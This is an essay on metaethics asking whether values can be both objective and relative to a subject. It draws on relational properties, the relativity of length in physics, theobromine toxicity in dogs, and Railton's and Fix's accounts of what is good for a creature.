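# Can values be objective and yet relative to the subject? Realism, projectivism and relational properties

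## What does it mean to call a value objective, or relative to a subject?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what values are, whether claims about them can be true and, if so, what makes them true. Much of it starts from the fact that people respond differently to the same things. Suppose Ana and Ben share a dish of asparagus, and Ana finds it delicious while Ben finds it disgusting. At least four accounts fit their different responses, so the example alone does not show that the deliciousness is only in Ana and not in the asparagus, or that the same is true of beauty or goodness.

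- One of them is mistaken. The dish is delicious or it is not, and whoever thinks otherwise has got it wrong.
- The dish stands in different relations to the two of them. It is delicious to Ana and disgusting to Ben, much as chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to people.
- Each of them projects a reaction. The food causes pleasure in one and revulsion in the other, and each experiences that reaction as if it were a quality of the food.
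- The dish has a value that only one of them can detect, as some listeners can hear that a note is flat and others cannot.

The mistake reading and the detection reading both fit axiological realism, the view that things have value whether or not anyone responds to it. On the mistake reading, someone who misses the value has judged badly, whereas on the detection reading they may have reasoned well but lack the palate. Ana could be the one who lacks it, if Ben's disgust detects something real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes Bernard Williams's related idea that some truths need concepts which only people with a certain way of life possess, and that such truths are "real but visible only from a certain angle".

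The fact that Ana and Ben differ does not by itself favour any of the four readings. Tappolet and Rossi (2015), in *What is value?*, point out that scientists disagree too, and hardly anyone infers that there is nothing for them to be right about. An argument from disagreement needs a further premise, for instance that people would still disagree about value if they were perfectly rational and knew all the relevant facts. Even that premise would mostly count against the mistake reading, because lasting disagreement is what we would expect if deliciousness were relational or if one of the two had a better palate.

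### The missing place

Evaluative properties, such as being good, admirable, shameful or delicious, are those that people ascribe to a thing when they assess its worth. Tappolet and Rossi admit that this definition is circular, since to assess a thing's worth is to evaluate it, but they doubt that a much better one is possible. They distinguish evaluative properties from deontic ones, such as being obligatory or forbidden.

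A relational property is a property that a thing has only in relation to something else, such as being poisonous to dogs. Write V(x) for "x has value V", and V(x, s) for "x has value V in relation to s". The first has one place to fill and the second has two. Now let V be deliciousness, d the dish, a Ana and b Ben, and compare:

V(d) and not-V(d)

V(d, a) and not-V(d, b)

The first line is a contradiction. The second is not, but it looks like one when a speaker leaves out the second place, as people often do. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, uses the example "It is raining". Someone who asserts this in New York does not contradict someone who denies it at the same moment in Chicago, because each leaves the listener to fill in where and when. The University of Vermont's *A summary of Myles Burnyeat's article 'Knowledge is Perception'* describes a mouse that is both large and small,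 which is no longer puzzling once one says what it is large or small in relation to.

A value is subject-relative if it holds in relation to a particular subject, so it can hold for one subject and not another. For example, a dish can be good for Ana but not for her guest. It is still a contradiction to say that the dish is both good and not good for Ana. People can also be wrong about such values, as when Ana misjudges whether the dish is good for her guest.

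The claim that a place is missing can be about words or about the world. On the first reading, "delicious" has always been short for "delicious to me". On the second, people have always meant a one-place property, but no dish has it, and the closest property that dishes do have is a two-place one. Boghossian takes the claim about the world to be basic. His model is simultaneity, which turned out to hold only relative to a frame of reference (a state of motion), though nobody before Einstein had meant that by the word. If relativism were only a thesis about words, there might still be one-place facts about value that our language does not describe.

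The second place also raises a problem. If Ana asserts V(d, a) and Ben denies V(d, b), they no longer disagree, though people arguing over dinner feel that they do. Some philosophers want to keep what they call faultless disagreement. In Max Kölbel's definition, which Boghossian quotes, one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. The relational reading cannot allow this, because it removes the fault by giving Ana and Ben different propositions. John MacFarlane's alternative, as Dasgupta explains in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (2025), keeps a single judgement and lets its truth vary with whoever assesses it. Critics answer that disagreeing with people just is finding some fault in their view. Losing the disagreement seems bearable when it is about asparagus, but is much harder to accept when it is about cruelty.

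### Senses of "objective"

Whether a value can be both relative and objective depends largely on what "objective" means. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, compares two facts about a diamond, that it consists of carbon and that it is worth $1000. If everyone believed it was not carbon, everyone would be wrong, but if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more. The first fact, unlike the second, is judgement-independent, meaning that nobody's believing it makes it true. Judgement-independence is about the least that anyone could mean by calling a fact objective.

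A stronger sense of objectivity is mind-independence. A fact is mind-independent if no mental state, including feelings and desires, makes it true. The fact that Ben dislikes oysters is about his mind, so it fails this test, but it passes the weaker one because Ben can be wrong about it. He may have told himself for years that he likes oysters because he wanted to be like his friends, who do.

Joyce warns that mind-dependence is a slippery notion. Cars exist because people with minds designed them, but a parked car stays where it is whether or not anyone thinks about it. The wrongness of an act usually depends on something mental, such as the pain it causes, so every moral view could end up counted as "mind-dependent", which would make the label useless. Tappolet and Rossi, who use the strong sense, make an exception for cases in which the thing being evaluated is itself psychological. That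 seems right. Without minds there would be no pain, but it doesn't follow that pain is bad only because someone takes an attitude towards it.

Dasgupta uses "subjective" in yet another sense, calling a judgement subjective if its truth depends on one's point of view. The salt is to the right of the pepper from Ana's chair, but to the left of it from Ben's chair opposite. Judgements about left and right therefore count as subjective, though the "point of view" here is only a position in space. This definition makes "objective but relative to a subject" sound close to a contradiction, but the conflict is mostly verbal, because only the incomplete judgement varies in truth. Once the place is specified ("to the right of the pepper from Ana's chair"), Ben can check the claim from his own side of the table and has to agree.

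Dasgupta also separates the truth of a judgement from the choice of its concepts. Whether a footballer is off-side depends on where the players are (roughly, on whether she is nearer the goal than the second-last opponent when the pass comes), not on the referee's tastes. But people invented the category. In 1866 the rule mentioned the third-last opponent, and nothing outside human preferences makes one version better than the other. Negative charge, however, is arguably a category that exists independently of us. For full objectivity, Dasgupta requires both the truth of a judgement and the choice of its concepts to be independent of human preferences. A relational value might well meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, it could be a fact that a diet suits Ana, even though only creatures who care about health would have a word for it.

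### Relational does not mean mind-dependent

Whether a property is relational and whether it depends on minds are separate matters, and all four combinations occur in everyday life.

| | Mind-independent | Mind-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Not relational | The diamond consists of carbon | Ana is in pain |
| Relational | Chocolate is poisonous to dogs | The dish tastes good to Ana |

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, Joyce argues for a similar separation between relativity and dependence on minds. John may be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, and neither fact depends on what anyone thinks. Conversely, if "x is good" meant "Caesar approves of x", goodness would depend entirely on a mind but would not vary from speaker to speaker. In the notation this is V(x, Caesar), where Caesar always fills the second place. So a property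 can be relational without being relative to the speaker. Juruś (2022), in *The Being of Values*, reports a comparable distinction in Nicolai Hartmann, a German philosopher who held that values are absolute even where they involve a relation. Hartmann's example was food, which is food only in relation to something that eats it, regardless of what anyone is conscious of.

It follows that the opposite of relativism is absolutism, the view that the truth of a value claim does not have to be relativised to any individual or group. Joyce imagines someone who thinks that different duties bind different castes and who, when asked why, answers that the universe simply is that way. This view is unattractive, but it is both relativist and realist. Confusing the two distinctions has also muddled psychological research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many studies of whether ordinary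 people think morality is objective seem to have measured whether they think it is absolute. Philosophers also use the terms inconsistently. The encyclopedia's entry on relativism lists objectivism among the positions that relativists traditionally reject, on the ground that relativists relate values to something in our mental lives. Many do, but the examples of poison and height show that a relation need not be of that kind.

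### Relative to what?

We learn very little from writing value as V(x, s) until we specify s. It may be the person who benefits or is harmed. If Ben is allergic to asparagus, a dish containing it is bad for him, however it tastes. It may be a perceiver, someone to whom the dish tastes a certain way. It may be an evaluator, from whose position an outcome is better or worse. Ana, who cooked the dish, may have a reason to want the evening to go well that a stranger lacks. Or s may be a set of standards, since a dish can be excellent by the rules of a cookery contest and poor by those of a hospital kitchen.

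We have no reason to expect the same answer for all of these. Ben would still have his allergy if he had no feelings about food, but the good taste that Ana enjoys would not exist if she had none. Showing that benefit is a matter of fact therefore establishes nothing about taste, still less about morality.

It is also not always obvious what s is. Dasgupta notes that "It makes me laugh, but it's not funny" makes sense, whereas "It tastes great to me, but it's not tasty" hardly does. A possible explanation is that cultural norms help determine what is funny, while what is tasty depends only on the individual's palate. He also considers a theory on which being red is looking red to typical human beings. On that theory s is the whole species, so it would not vary between human cultures, and we could very easily overlook that redness is relative to a subject.

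The question of what or whom something is good for is an old one. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Aristippus asks Socrates whether he knows of anything good, planning to show that whatever Socrates names is sometimes bad. Socrates asks whether he means good for a fever, for an eye disease or for hunger. He adds that he neither knows nor wants to know of anything that is good in relation to nothing.

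### Protagoras's wind and Hobbes's appetites

Around 500 BC, Heraclitus remarked that fish can drink sea water and thrive on it while people cannot (Fordham University, *heraklitos fragments*). But the oldest extended statement of the problem is in Plato's *Theaetetus*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates observes that when the same wind blows, one person may feel cold and another not (Perseus Digital Library translation). He asks whether the wind is cold or not cold in itself, or whether, as the sophist Protagoras held, it is cold for the person who feels cold and not for the other. Theaetetus sides with Protagoras.

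Socrates then draws out a much stronger claim. He equates the wind's seeming cold to someone with that person's perceiving it as cold, and infers that things are, for each person, as that person perceives them, so no perception is ever false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* calls the thesis that things are to any human just as they appear to that human "phenomenal subjectivism". In the notation, V(x, s) holds whenever x seems V to s. A two-place relation doesn't have to work this way. A wind draws heat faster from Ana, who has just been swimming, than from Ben, who is dry, whether or not either of them notices, and a numb walker can feel fine while dangerously cold.

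The dialogue also shows how the device can be pushed too far. Dreams seem to count against Protagoras, since things are often not as they seem to a dreamer. The reply on his behalf is that the dreamer and the waker are different people, because a different perception makes a different perceiver. But then s has shrunk to a moment of experience, and nobody can be wrong about anything. If we may subdivide s whenever a conflict arises, the second place explains nothing, so anyone who holds that a value is relational ought to say beforehand what it is relative to.

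Subjectivism is the view that the attitudes of some person or group make a value claim true. Thomas Hobbes defends it in *Leviathan* (1651), in a chapter that appears in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Man*. He describes desire as the small beginning of a movement towards a thing, and aversion as the beginning of a movement away from it. According to Hobbes, people call whatever they desire good. The word is "ever used with relation to the person that useth" it, and nothing is good simply and absolutely. He expects people to differ because the body changes continually, so the same thing will not always arouse the same appetite even in one man, let alone in everyone.

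But Hobbes does not keep s fixed. Where there is a commonwealth, he holds, the rule of good and evil is set by the person who represents it, or by a judge whom the disputing parties have agreed to accept. A single authority then replaces the speaker's appetite as the standard, and good becomes the same for all the subjects, much as it would with Caesar's approval. In a passage that Juruś quotes, Hobbes writes that "whatsoever is good, is good for someone or other". One can accept that sentence and still reject his subjectivism, since people often desire what is bad for them. Hobbes partly concedes this when he calls some goods merely apparent, because the person who wants them has not foreseen enough of the consequences.

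Even Hobbes's goods pass the weaker test for objectivity. Whether Ana desires the asparagus is a fact about Ana, and neither she nor Ben can make it true by believing it. Hobbes's goods fail the stronger test because a desire is a mental state. A subjectivist can therefore accept judgement-independence, and establishing it does little to support the view that values are both relative and objective. It is harder to show that a value can hold for Ana and not for Ben without consisting in what either of them feels or wants.

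## How can a length be relative and still be a fact?

Length is an example of something both relative and factual. The same rod can be 10 m long relative to one thing and 8 m long relative to another, and neither length depends on anyone's feelings. Physicists discovered this kind of relativity in two stages, first for motion and then for time and length.

In 1632 Galileo argued that someone in a ship's closed cabin could not tell from watching water drip or insects fly whether the ship was at anchor or sailing smoothly. If Ana walks towards the bow at 1 m per second while the ship sails at 5 m per second, her speed is 1 m per second relative to the ship and 6 m per second relative to the shore. The ship and the shore are different frames of reference. For Galileo, speed depended on the frame of reference, but the length of a table and the time between two meals did not.

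In 1905 Albert Einstein kept Galileo's principle that the laws of physics are the same in every uniformly moving frame, and added that light travels at the same speed in all of them (about 300,000 km per second, written c). These cannot both be true if speeds add up as they do on Ana's ship. To resolve the conflict, Einstein gave up an assumption that hardly anyone had questioned, that two events that happen at the same time in one frame do so in every frame. Length then also varies between frames, because measuring a moving object's length requires noting where both of its ends are at the same moment.

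### The rod and the two flashes

Suppose Ana floats beside the midpoint of a 10 m rod at rest relative to her, with a lamp at each end, A and B. Ben flies along the rod from A towards B at 0.6c. The lamps flash, and the light from both reaches Ana at the same instant. She is equally far from the two lamps, and light from each travels at c, so in her frame they flashed at the same time.

In Ben's frame, Ana and the rod are moving backwards. She is moving towards the point where A flashed and away from the point where B flashed, so the light from B has further to travel to reach her. Ben agrees that the light from both lamps reaches her at the same instant, and in his frame too it all travels at c, so in his frame B flashed first.

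The equations that give the size of the difference are known as the Lorentz transformation. If two events are a distance Δx and a time Δt apart in Ana's frame, then in Ben's frame, which moves at speed v relative to hers, they are Δx′ and Δt′ apart:

Δx′ = γ(Δx − vΔt)

Δt′ = γ(Δt − vΔx/c²)

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At 0.6c, γ is 1/√0.64, or 1.25. The flashes are simultaneous and 10 m apart in Ana's frame. In Ben's frame they are 1.25 × 10 = 12.5 m apart, and one comes about 25 nanoseconds after the other, the time light takes to travel 1.25 × 0.6 × 10 = 7.5 m.

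In Ben's frame, the 12.5 m between the flashes includes the distance the rod moves in the 25 nanoseconds between them, which at 0.6c is 4.5 m. When A flashes, end B is therefore 12.5 − 4.5 = 8 m away, and that is the rod's length in his frame.

| | Ana's frame | Ben's frame |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the rod | 10 m | 8 m |
| Distance between the flashes | 10 m | 12.5 m |
| Time between the flashes | 0 | about 25 nanoseconds |
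| Squared interval between the flashes | −100 m² | −100 m² |

The last row gives the squared interval, which is invariant, meaning that it is the same in every frame. It is the square of the distance light would travel in the time between two events, minus the square of the distance between the events. For Ana this is 0 − 10² = −100. For Ben it is 7.5² − 12.5² = 56.25 − 156.25, which is also −100. The negative value means that not even light could get from one flash to the other in time, so neither can have caused the other, and their order can vary with the frame. When the squared interval is positive, one event could have influenced the other, and every frame puts them in the same order.

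Ben's instruments work properly, and he has already allowed for the time the light took to reach him, so the 8 m is not an optical illusion. The effect is also mutual. If Ben's ship carries a rod that is 10 m long in his frame and points in his direction of flight, that rod is 8 m long in Ana's frame. Each rod is then shorter than the other, which is not a contradiction once we specify the frame for each comparison, as we specified Ana or Ben for the asparagus.

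### Does mass vary as well?

Philosophers often say that mass, too, varies with the reference frame. Rolston (1982), in *Are Values in Nature Subjective or Objective?*, writes that Einstein showed length, mass, time and motion to be observer dependent. Gilbert Harman uses the relativity of mass as a model for moral relativism. Whether they are right about mass depends on which quantity they mean by "mass".

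Relativistic mass does vary between frames. It is the rest mass multiplied by γ, so a 1 kg weight at rest beside Ana has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg in Ben's frame. The physicist Max Born meant this quantity when he wrote in 1962 that a body's mass is "a relative quantity". *What is mass?* quotes his remark in defending the older usage, which is now most common outside research. *myPhysmatics* (2025) describes as "ubiquitous" in popular science the statement that a body's mass rises with its velocity.

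But physicists now mostly use "mass" for rest mass, which is 1 kg in every frame, including Ana's and Ben's. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, insisted that modern relativity theory has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity. Einstein came to a similar opinion. In a letter quoted in *On the Abuse and Use of Relativistic Mass* (Oas, 2008), he advised against introducing the mass of a moving body, which he thought nobody could define clearly, and recommended speaking of its momentum and energy instead.

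Energy and momentum do vary with the frame. In Ben's frame the weight has an energy of 1.25 kg × c² and a momentum of 0.75 kg × c. The difference between the squares of these numbers is 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1, the square of the weight's rest mass in kilograms. So rest mass is related to energy and momentum much as the squared interval is related to time and distance. Duerr and Pitts (2026), in *From Mass to Energy-Momentum*, accordingly read Einstein's E = mc² as a link between mass and rest energy, the energy a system has in the frame where its momentum is zero. They also argue that mass is no longer fundamental in relativistic field theory, and that energy and momentum obey conservation laws there while mass need not. A quantity can therefore be the same in every frame without being fundamental.

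In a reply to Okun that Oas quotes, Wolfgang Rindler kept relativistic mass as a "useful heuristic concept" that gave him a feeling for the size of a body's momentum at various speeds. That seems harmless for an expert, but Oas thinks the notion misleads everyone else because it suggests that something happens inside the moving object, as if it had acquired more atoms. One popular book says that muons (short-lived particles rather like heavy electrons) are literally about 22 times as heavy when they travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light. A muon gains no mass in its own frame, and Oas objects that such statements are indeterminate because they do not mention a frame.

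Oas's best example is a set of drawings in a book by Eric Chaisson. A girl stands on a scale, first at rest and then at two increasing speeds, and the pointer climbs. If the drawings show the same girl from different frames, this is impossible, because the pointer rests against the same number on the dial in every frame. As Ben flies past, he may assign the girl a different energy and the scale a different shape than Ana does, but he must read the same number.

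### Relative to other objects

Length and mass may also be relational in a way that has nothing to do with motion. According to comparativism, the fundamental facts about a quantity are ratios between objects, such as that this rod is ten times as long as that stick. The rival view is that each object has its own length or mass, and the ratios follow from these.

The main argument for comparativism is that nobody could detect the extra facts. If every mass in the universe had been twice as great, with everything else adjusted to match, scales would balance as they do now and every object would have the same mass relative to the standard kilogram. Believing in a difference that nobody could ever detect seems extravagant.

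Opponents answer that doubling every mass would make an observable difference unless something else changed too. Suppose a stone leaves a small airless planet just fast enough to escape its gravity. In Newton's theory the speed needed is √(2GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and r its radius. If every mass doubled while G and all the distances and speeds stayed the same, the speed needed would rise by about 41 per cent and the stone would fall back. The ratios between the masses would be unchanged, which suggests that they leave something out. Comparativists can reply that the stone's later path also consists of relations between objects, so the two histories do differ in terms they accept. But they can then no longer predict the path from the mass ratios, distances and speeds at the start.

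This dispute is independent of the one about frames. A metre stick that lies alongside Ana's rod is 0.8 m long in Ben's frame, where the rod is 8 m long, so the rod is ten times as long as the stick in both frames. Under comparativism, an object's length is relative to another object, whereas in relativity it is relative to a frame.

Values can also be comparative without being relative to a subject. *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (O'Neill 1992) gives the example of rarity, which seems to confer value on some plants and animals. An orchid's rarity depends on how many others exist, not on who is looking at it. O'Neill therefore distinguishes the values that things have through their relations to other objects from the narrower class that they have through their relations to human beings. Even this narrower class includes values that don't depend on usefulness or enjoyment, such as the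 value some people see in wilderness because human beings have left no mark on it.

### What makes a relative length factual

Length is relative but still real. To find out whether a value could be both in the same way, we need to know what makes a relative length real. At least five features of the rod are relevant.

- It has its length relative to a specified frame. "The rod is 8 m long" is incomplete, but "the rod is 8 m long in Ben's frame" is not.
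- Neither belief nor any other state of mind makes the claim true. Ana can misread her tape measure and be wrong about the rod's length in her own frame, so being at rest in a frame does not make her an authority on it, as Protagoras made each person an authority on the wind.
- Everyone who measures and calculates correctly agrees on the value in each frame. Ben does not have to leave his ship to work out that the rod is 10 m long in Ana's.
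- A law converts the values in one frame into the values in another. Given the speed between the frames, the times and distances in Ana's frame fix those in Ben's.
- Some quantities are invariant. The squared interval and the number on the scale are the same in every frame, which is a reason to think that Ana and Ben are measuring one world and not just describing two private ones.

Muons show how little the relativity of length and time depends on observers, since they were reaching the ground long before there were any. Many form about 15 km up, when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. A muon lasts on average about 2.2 millionths of a second in its own frame, long enough to cover only about 660 m at close to the speed of light, yet many reach the ground. In the ground's frame, a muon travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light lasts about 22 times as long. In the muon's frame, it lasts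 no longer than usual, but the 15 km of air is less than 700 m thick. The times and lengths differ between the two frames, but the muon reaches the ground in both.

The five features are not equally important. Agreement alone proves little, since people might agree because they all have the same palate. The conversion law and the invariants are more impressive, but a relational property can be factual without them. It is a fact that chocolate poisons dogs, though no equation as tidy as Lorentz's converts its effect on them into its effect on people. We can instead explain the difference by the fact that dogs break down one of the substances in chocolate much more slowly than we do. It is a further question whether a relative value would need a conversion law or only a looser explanation like this one.

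### Callicott's argument from physics

Some environmental philosophers have drawn a different lesson from modern physics. They argue that nothing is objective in the old sense, so value is no less objective than mass. J. Baird Callicott took this view in 1985, describing mass and motion, colour and flavour, good and evil, and beauty and ugliness as "potentialities which are actualized in relation to us or to similarly constituted organisms" (quoted in Attfield 2001, *Postmodernism, Value and Objectivity*). On this view, a forest has the potential to be good, just as it has the potential to be green or to have mass, and each potential is realized when a suitable creature is present.

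The physics that Callicott relies on is mainly quantum theory. As Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, restates the argument, nobody can obtain information about an electron without exchanging energy with it, so the observer is a physical thing like any other. At that scale the exchange also disturbs what one is observing. He concludes that Descartes's clean division between minds that know and objects that they know has broken down. Value is then not wholly objective, but neither are position and velocity. (Earlier in the same essay he counts the mass of a billiard ball among the properties that belong to a thing's own constitution, and contrasts it with value, though he is there setting out the modern outlook that he hopes to replace.)

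O'Neill lays out the general form of the argument in three steps:

1. Values are like colours and flavours in that they depend on an observer.
2. Quantum theory has shown that all properties depend on an observer.
3. So values are as real as mass or shape.

O'Neill rejects every part of this argument. The second step relies on the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg and is only one of many. Even that interpretation may not have the consequence Callicott needs, because it can be taken as a method for predicting the results of experiments, with no commitments about what exists between them. Attfield adds that Bohr need not have held that electrons would lack position and velocity if there were no observers. O'Neill also denies the first step, because grass does not stop being green when nobody looks at it. And he finds the conclusion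 too weak. If every property depended on observers, values would have the same status as mass, but only because mass would depend on observers too, which does not help someone who wants to show that values are objective.

Rolston, who was also trying to defend objective value in nature, had been drawn to this comparison of physics with value theory some years earlier. He wrote that if physics cannot describe the world as it is in itself, there is as much or as little reason to call physics objective as to call value theory objective. But he added that the effects Einstein predicted also appear in clocks, cameras and meters, and that the blurring of an electron's position does not stop us knowing that there is a hawk in the spruce tree. Attfield similarly argues that we could not translate everything we say about middle-sized objects into statements about electrons, so even a proof that the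 properties of electrons depend on observers would not settle whether the properties of forests do.

Callicott later withdrew much of this argument. In *My Reply*, he admits that he is not clear about which interpretation of quantum theory he endorses and does not know all of them. He also denies ever having meant that uncertainty among electrons causes anything similar at the scale of human life. He now draws a historical connection. Atomism in natural philosophy and individualism in moral philosophy rose together in the fifth century BC and again in the seventeenth century AD, so the decline of atomism may lead to the decline of individualism. He calls this speculation, mixed with hope. It may correctly predict what people will come to believe, but it gives no reason to think that they will be right. *Callicott and the Metaphysical Basis of Ecocentric Morality* objects that the original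 argument's parallel between quantum theory and value is unsupported, and the historical version does not support it either.

Relative lengths can seem to depend on a mind mainly because of the word "observer". In relativity, an observer stands for a frame, which is a state of motion. The rod is 8 m long relative to Ben's ship whether Ben is awake, asleep or not on board. We say "Ben measures 8 m" because people take measurements, but nothing in the Lorentz transformation refers to a person, so a length can be relative to a frame without depending on a mind.

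Quantum theory is a harder case, because a measurement can affect the result. But Callicott describes an exchange of energy, and an electron can exchange energy with a detector that nobody ever reads. Some physicists have suggested that only a conscious observer completes a measurement, but Callicott would have to argue for that reading, and he does not. Heisenberg's principle also gives no reason to put mass on his list, because it limits how sharply a particle can have both a position and a momentum, and sets no such limit on an electron's rest mass.

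A better way to sort Callicott's list is to ask what each property could be relative to. Length can be relative to an empty spaceship. Flavour needs a creature that can taste, and Callicott's phrase "similarly constituted organisms" fits that case well. Goodness and beauty could each be like length or like flavour, and perhaps they differ from each other. A forest may be good for the owls that nest in it whatever they feel about it, while its beauty may need someone who can see it.

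## Is what is good for someone a fact about the world?

The same substance can be bad for one creature and not for another. Theobromine, a stimulant related to caffeine, makes chocolate dangerous to dogs. Dogs tend to vomit and become restless at around 20 mg per kilogram of body weight, risk heart problems from about 40 to 50 mg, and may have seizures from about 60 mg. A 100 g bar of dark chocolate contains roughly 500 mg. For a 10 kg terrier that is 50 mg per kilogram, which is an emergency. A 70 kg person who eats the same bar gets about 7 mg per kilogram and will probably notice nothing.

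Much of this contrast is due to body size, and several grams of theobromine would make a person ill too. But people also get rid of half a dose in about seven hours, whereas dogs need about seventeen and a half. After a day, a person has about 9 per cent of the dose left and a dog about 39 per cent. A dog that eats a little chocolate every evening therefore builds up a higher level of theobromine than a person with the same habit would.

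So "poisonous to" has a third place, for the dose, and none of the three needs to be filled by an opinion. The chocolate can poison the terrier even though the terrier wants it and its owner may think it harmless. Toxicology also has a limited counterpart to the conversion law for lengths, since body weights and clearance rates help predict one animal's response from another's.

The phrase "good for" has several uses, as Rosati points out in *Welfare and Rational Fit*. A hammer is good for driving nails. Cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner because it keeps the machine as its users want it. We might also say that an outcome is good from Ana's point of view, even if it does nothing for her. This section is about what is good for Ana in the sense of benefiting her, or making her own life go better. Philosophers call this her welfare or well-being.

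Toxicology alone doesn't explain what benefit is. A toxicologist can establish that theobromine causes seizures without a theory of why seizures are bad for a dog. Seizures are obviously bad for a dog, but an account of "good for" has to explain what makes them bad.

### The traveller who wanted milk

The best-known attempt to explain what is good for someone using only natural facts is by the American philosopher Peter Railton. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts from a person's wants, conscious or unconscious, which he calls subjective interests. He compares them to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to Ana because of what sugar is like and what she is like. Similarly, she wants a thing because her constitution makes it attractive to her. Each want therefore depends on a set of facts about the person, the thing and the surroundings, which Railton calls the want's reduction basis.

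Wants are a poor guide to a person's good, because they often come from ignorance or confusion. Railton therefore idealises them:

1. Take an actual person, A.
2. Imagine A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, psychology, history and circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning about means to his ends.
3. Ask what A+ would want A to want, supposing that A+ were about to find himself in A's position.
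4. Identify the facts about A and his circumstances that would lead A+ to this answer. These facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest.
5. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

The third step is to ask what A+ would want for A, since the two may need different things. For example, A+ has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but A may need it badly.

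Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this, as well as how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids and how quickly they would help. He would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though he wants milk.

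Lonnie can therefore be wrong about what is good for him, and Railton argues that facts of this kind also explain how people fare. Suppose another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear fluids, and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and the explanation is that Tad's wants matched his interests better. Tad's *belief* that they matched would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could be just as convinced about the milk and still feel awful.

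Interests can also change wants. After the milk, Lonnie notices a sign for 7-Up, a brand he knows from home, and drinks several bottles. By the next morning he feels much better. He doesn't realise that he was dehydrated, but the next time he falls ill abroad he looks for 7-Up or something like it, and after enough trips he wants clear drinks whenever he feels that way. His wants have moved towards what is good for him. Railton thinks that people learn many of their interests like this, by trial and error. He cautiously predicts, for instance, that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike. He also stresses that the process is unreliable, and that someone can live an ordinary life without ever discovering some of their most basic interests.

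Railton holds that a realist about anything must show that it exists whether or not we think it does, and that it can affect us in ways that shape what we think. Lonnie's interest in clear fluids has both features. Railton calls such value "relational rather than absolute", since it exists only because human beings do. But he holds that the facts behind it are "objective in the same sense that such non-relational entities as stones are", because they do not depend merely on how we conceive of them.

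### Is Lonnie-Plus a witness or a judge?

On Railton's account, what is good for a person is clearly judgement-independent. It is less clear that it is mind-independent, because the account refers to what somebody would want.

Railton answers that what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie is only a sign of what is good for Lonnie. He compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the relevant physics and estimates a one in five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The ideally informed person would give that estimate because the chance is one in five, not the other way round. In the same way, according to Railton, the facts about Lonnie's body and situation make it true that he has an interest in clear fluids, and explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them.

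Some of those facts are mental, such as Lonnie's tastes and his homesickness, but that need not make value subjective. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, distinguishes the features that a value rests on from whatever constitutes it as a value, and borrows an illustration from chess. A rook on a1 may take a queen on a7 because no piece stands between them, but the position of the pieces permits the move only because a social convention fixes the rules. If attitudes are like the pieces, they are among the things that make something good for Ana, much as her pain is among the things that make an injury bad, and an objectivist can accept that. Subjectivism, as Rønnow-Rasmussen defines it, is the claim that attitudes play the part of the rules.

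Lonnie's dislike of clear fluids is plainly a fact about him. It is harder to say what kind of fact the wants of Lonnie-Plus are. An ascetic could be as dehydrated as Lonnie but, even when fully informed, want himself to go thirsty. On Railton's account water may not be good for him, though his blood and kidneys are in the same state as Lonnie's. Railton can reply that the ascetic's psychology is one of the facts that determine his interests, so his interests can differ from Lonnie's. But we still need to know why those facts give him an interest in going thirsty, and the only answer available seems to be that they would lead the informed ascetic to want it. The uranium's rate of decay raises no such question, because the laws of physics fix it regardless of anybody's estimate. Railton's comparison therefore seems to me to imply more independence from desire than his account supports.

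He accepts some of the consequences, allowing that a few people may be "put together" so that they need unappetising things to flourish. He would rather say that those things are good for them but morally or aesthetically bad than insist that such things could never be part of anyone's good.

### Need and capacity

Earlier relational theorists disagreed about whether value depends on desire. Ralph Barton Perry, an American philosopher, argued in the 1920s that a thing has value when someone takes an interest in it, where interest covers wanting, liking and their opposites. Whether someone takes an interest in something is a matter of fact, so Perry's values are relational and judgement-independent. But on his theory, the milk has value as soon as Lonnie craves it. In the same decade, some philosophers, known as objective relativists, held that things have many of their properties only in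 relation to a situation or perspective, and that these relations are as much a part of nature as the things themselves. The theologian H. Richard Niebuhr applied this idea to value in 1937, making value relative to a creature's structure and needs rather than its desires. On such a theory, he wrote, God's value to human beings would depend on the human constitution, but not on their wanting God or being aware of any need.

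Fix develops a recent view of this kind in *Grounds of Goodness*. On this view, a thing is good for an animal to the extent that, and because, it helps the animal develop or exercise at least one of its characteristic capacities, and bad for it to the extent that it hinders this. A capacity here is a power to do something, such as walk, digest or speak. The power to be blown up by a bomb does not count, since that is something that happens to an animal. Each capacity has its own standard of success. Digesting well, for example, means breaking food down, distributing the nutrients and expelling the waste without being poisoned. Belladonna is bad for people to eat and good for rabbits because their digestive capacities differ. The antelope's escape is good for the antelope and bad for the lion.

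Fix mainly argues against the popular idea that things can be good for us only because we ourselves have value. Fix argues that a lion's value and a rabbit's value would have to be of the same basic kind, so neither could explain why meat is good for lions but not for rabbits. The animals' natures fully explain the difference, without any appeal to their value. Similarly, the fact that people are edible doesn't explain why lettuce is edible for them.

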